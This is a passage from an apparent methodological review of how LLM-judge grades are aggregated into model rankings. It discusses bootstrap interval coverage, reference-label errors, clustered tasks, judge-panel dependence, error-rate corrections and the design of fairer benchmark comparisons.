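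Automatic tests can also be wrong. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* used whether a software patch passed the project's tests as its reference label. A reviewer examined 175 failed patches that at least two judges had accepted, and disputed 41 of the labels (23%). The reviewer also disputed 86 of 175 labels (49%) for patches that had passed but that most judges had rejected. In both groups the judges and tests disagreed, so the error rate across all patches is presumably much lower. Still, when an aggregator disagrees with the reference label, the label is sometimes wrong.

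### Which questions the interval is about

An interval can describe a model's rank on the benchmark's own questions or its rank on all the questions the benchmark might have contained. A bootstrap interval is meant to cover the second. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* that scores on a fixed benchmark are no longer random once all the outcomes are known.

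Tests on real models usually measure coverage against the first target, because the answer key and the judges mark the same answers. If the judges were perfect, their average grades would equal the reference scores, and ranks without intervals would have 100% coverage. In such a test, an interval needs width only to allow for the judges' errors. When the bootstrap covers a rank that the plain mean misses, its interval, which is meant to reflect sampling uncertainty, happens to be wide enough to include a judge's error.

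This also affects what 95% coverage means. Suppose we know judge 1's error rates and build a correct 95% interval for A's accuracy over all possible questions. About 37% of the estimate's sampling variance comes from which of A's answers are right, and A's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions shares that variation. The interval therefore contains the benchmark accuracy about 98.7% of the time. If a method's intervals contain the benchmark accuracy only 95% of the time, they may be too narrow for accuracy on new questions.

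Held-out questions solve the problem only if there are enough of them. Suppose perfect judges grade half of the questions, and the reference comes from an answer key for the other half. The reference then has as much sampling error as the estimate, so a correct 95% interval for a model's accuracy contains the reference value only 83% of the time. If the reference set is nine times as large as the graded set, this rises to 94%. The percentages differ for ranks, but the reference set should still be much larger than the graded one, or the analysis should account for the reference's sampling error.

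Related questions complicate sampling further. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 software tasks, ten from each of 40 repositories. Treating the tasks as independent led to false claims of a difference in 18.8% of the simulations, compared with an intended 5%. Treating each repository as the unit reduced the rate to 3.5%. A bootstrap for such a benchmark should therefore draw whole repositories instead of single tasks.

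Live leaderboards need another guarantee because readers check them repeatedly. An interval with 95% coverage at one planned moment has more than a 5% chance of being wrong at least once over a long series of updates. In 200 simulated runs, Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after every task, up to 3,000 tasks. The intervals were right at every update in only 53.5% of the runs. Intervals designed for continuous monitoring were right at every update in 99.5% of the runs, but they were wider.

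### One panel and one generation of models

The five benchmarks in the simplex study are not independent tests of its method. Four of them used the same two judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The candidates on GPQA, MMLU Pro and Omni-MATH also largely overlap, and the newest of them, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025. The fifth benchmark, SummEval, used three older judges, including Llama 2. Vossler and colleagues deliberately chose relatively weak judges to show that their model works even with such judges.

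Results from one panel may not hold for another, because a change in one judge's leniency can reverse a ranking, as in the worked example. Stronger judges may make fewer such errors, which would help averaging and the bootstrap most, since neither allows for judge error. But newer judges can still share mistakes. The 32 mostly recent models that Li and colleagues tested counted as only about two independent judges.

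Kohli's study of nine judges shows how much panels can differ. It covered every panel that can be formed from the nine, including 84 of three judges and 126 of five. The average panel of three counted as 1.69 independent judges, but the best counted as 1.95, almost the same as the average panel of five. For six of the nine judges, removing just that judge made the majority vote more accurate. A test with one panel samples this variation only once, however many questions it uses.

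The study's good Bayesian results also depend on the choice of prior. They come from one family of priors, and the alternatives tested sometimes reversed the ranking. A convincing test would fix the prior before anyone sees the reference ranking.

Simulations can cover far more cases, and the true values are known exactly. But the results depend on how the grades are generated, and researchers often generate them from the model they favour, as Xu and colleagues did when testing judge weights. Lee and colleagues likewise tested their correction in simulations with one fixed pair of error rates, and found coverage close to 95%.

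Ameur and colleagues tested the same correction when the error rates vary. In their simulation, a judge grades the work of four agents, AI systems that solve tasks in many steps. It treats identical work identically, whichever agent produced it. But its accuracy depends on features of the work, and the agents differ in the work they produce. If the correction uses average error rates r₀ and w₀ while the judge's actual rates for candidate k are rₖ and wₖ, the corrected accuracy is wrong by

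[a(rₖ − r₀) + (1 − a)(wₖ − w₀)] / (r₀ − w₀).

For candidate C and judge 2, this is 0.40 × 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.27, so the correction puts C's accuracy at 0.87 instead of 0.60.

The simulated correction used the exact average error rates, so poor calibration data cannot explain its failure. Its nominal 95% intervals had average coverage of 1.6%, and it did not recover the full order of the four agents in any of 250 runs. Estimators that also used human labels on a random share of the tasks had coverage of 94% to 95%. This result and Lee and colleagues' are both correct for the judges they simulate, and which result applies to a real panel depends on whether the judges' error rates vary between candidates.

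Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges on web tasks, which gives some evidence that judges miss more successes when records are longer. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of the records, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length alone may not be the cause, since long records probably come from harder tasks. Either way, an agent that works in more steps would get a lower pass rate from these judges than an equally successful agent that works in fewer.

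### A fairer test

A fairer test would start with real answers to questions that have an answer key, so that the true scores do not depend on any judge. Researchers could add known errors to the judges' grades: general strictness, leniency towards one candidate, leniency that all judges share, and errors that grow with answer length. With three or more score levels, they could also vary how generously judges treat partly right answers. They should not generate all the cases from the model that one aggregator assumes.

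Vossler and colleagues took a step in this direction on GPQA. Whenever a judge graded a model from its own family, they changed any grade other than "correct" to "correct" with probability 0.8. Their Bayesian model had a coverage of 0.852 when it left out same-family grades, compared with 0.519 for the bootstrap. But the bootstrap could leave out the same grades, so this difference is mostly due to excluding them. When the Bayesian model included them, its coverage was 0.611, only 0.092 above the bootstrap's.

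The test should also repeat the comparison with many panels. The 18 judges in Xu and colleagues' largest dataset would allow 816 panels of three. Xu and colleagues drew random panels of 4 to 16 judges in their subsampling experiment, five times for each setting, but compared each method's scores only with the scores it produced from the full data. The same design would show how coverage varies from panel to panel if it used an answer key as the reference. Panels that share judges are not independent, so a large pool of judges matters more than a large number of combinations.

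For each panel, the judges would grade one set of questions, and the reference ranks would come from the answer key for a much larger set. The report should give coverage, average width, the interval score and the lowest coverage under any type of judge error. It should also give the rank correlation among the top candidates, because strong and weak models are easy to tell apart and including both can inflate the correlation.

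Several studies from 2026 already do parts of this. Arawjo simulated many combinations of judge bias, judge noise, sample size and number of human labels, and also used real judge data. The main check applied each of nine statistical tests to 2,046 scenarios with no real difference, with 200 repetitions per scenario. Tests on uncorrected judge scores often gave false positives, while versions that used human labels to correct the judge kept the false positive rate close to the intended level.

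Arawjo also found that, for most measures of agreement on rating scales, the risk of a false finding peaked when judges and humans agreed at about 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers call "almost perfect". One likely reason is that when a judge has little random error, a small bias looks statistically significant. High agreement with humans is therefore not enough to justify treating a judge's grades as the truth.

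In the same study, most bootstrap intervals were too narrow on benchmarks with fewer than 100 questions, even for ordinary means without any judge error. One variant, the smooth bootstrap, reached the intended coverage on graded scores, but its intervals became too wide as the sample grew. On small benchmarks, some of the bootstrap's missing coverage may therefore come from the method itself. A fairer test should include perfect judges as a baseline to separate this effect from judge error.

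Ameur and colleagues also varied how strongly three judges' errors depend on one another. As the dependence grew, the average error of an estimate made without human labels rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points, while an estimate that used human labels for 10% of the tasks stayed within one point. In another simulation, their rank intervals contained all the true ranks in all 1,000 runs. This shows that the intervals are safe, but we would need their widths to judge whether they are informative.

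These simulations mostly concern average scores, differences between systems, or a few agents. None compares averaging, the bootstrap, Bradley-Terry and a Bayesian model on rankings from many panels of real judges.
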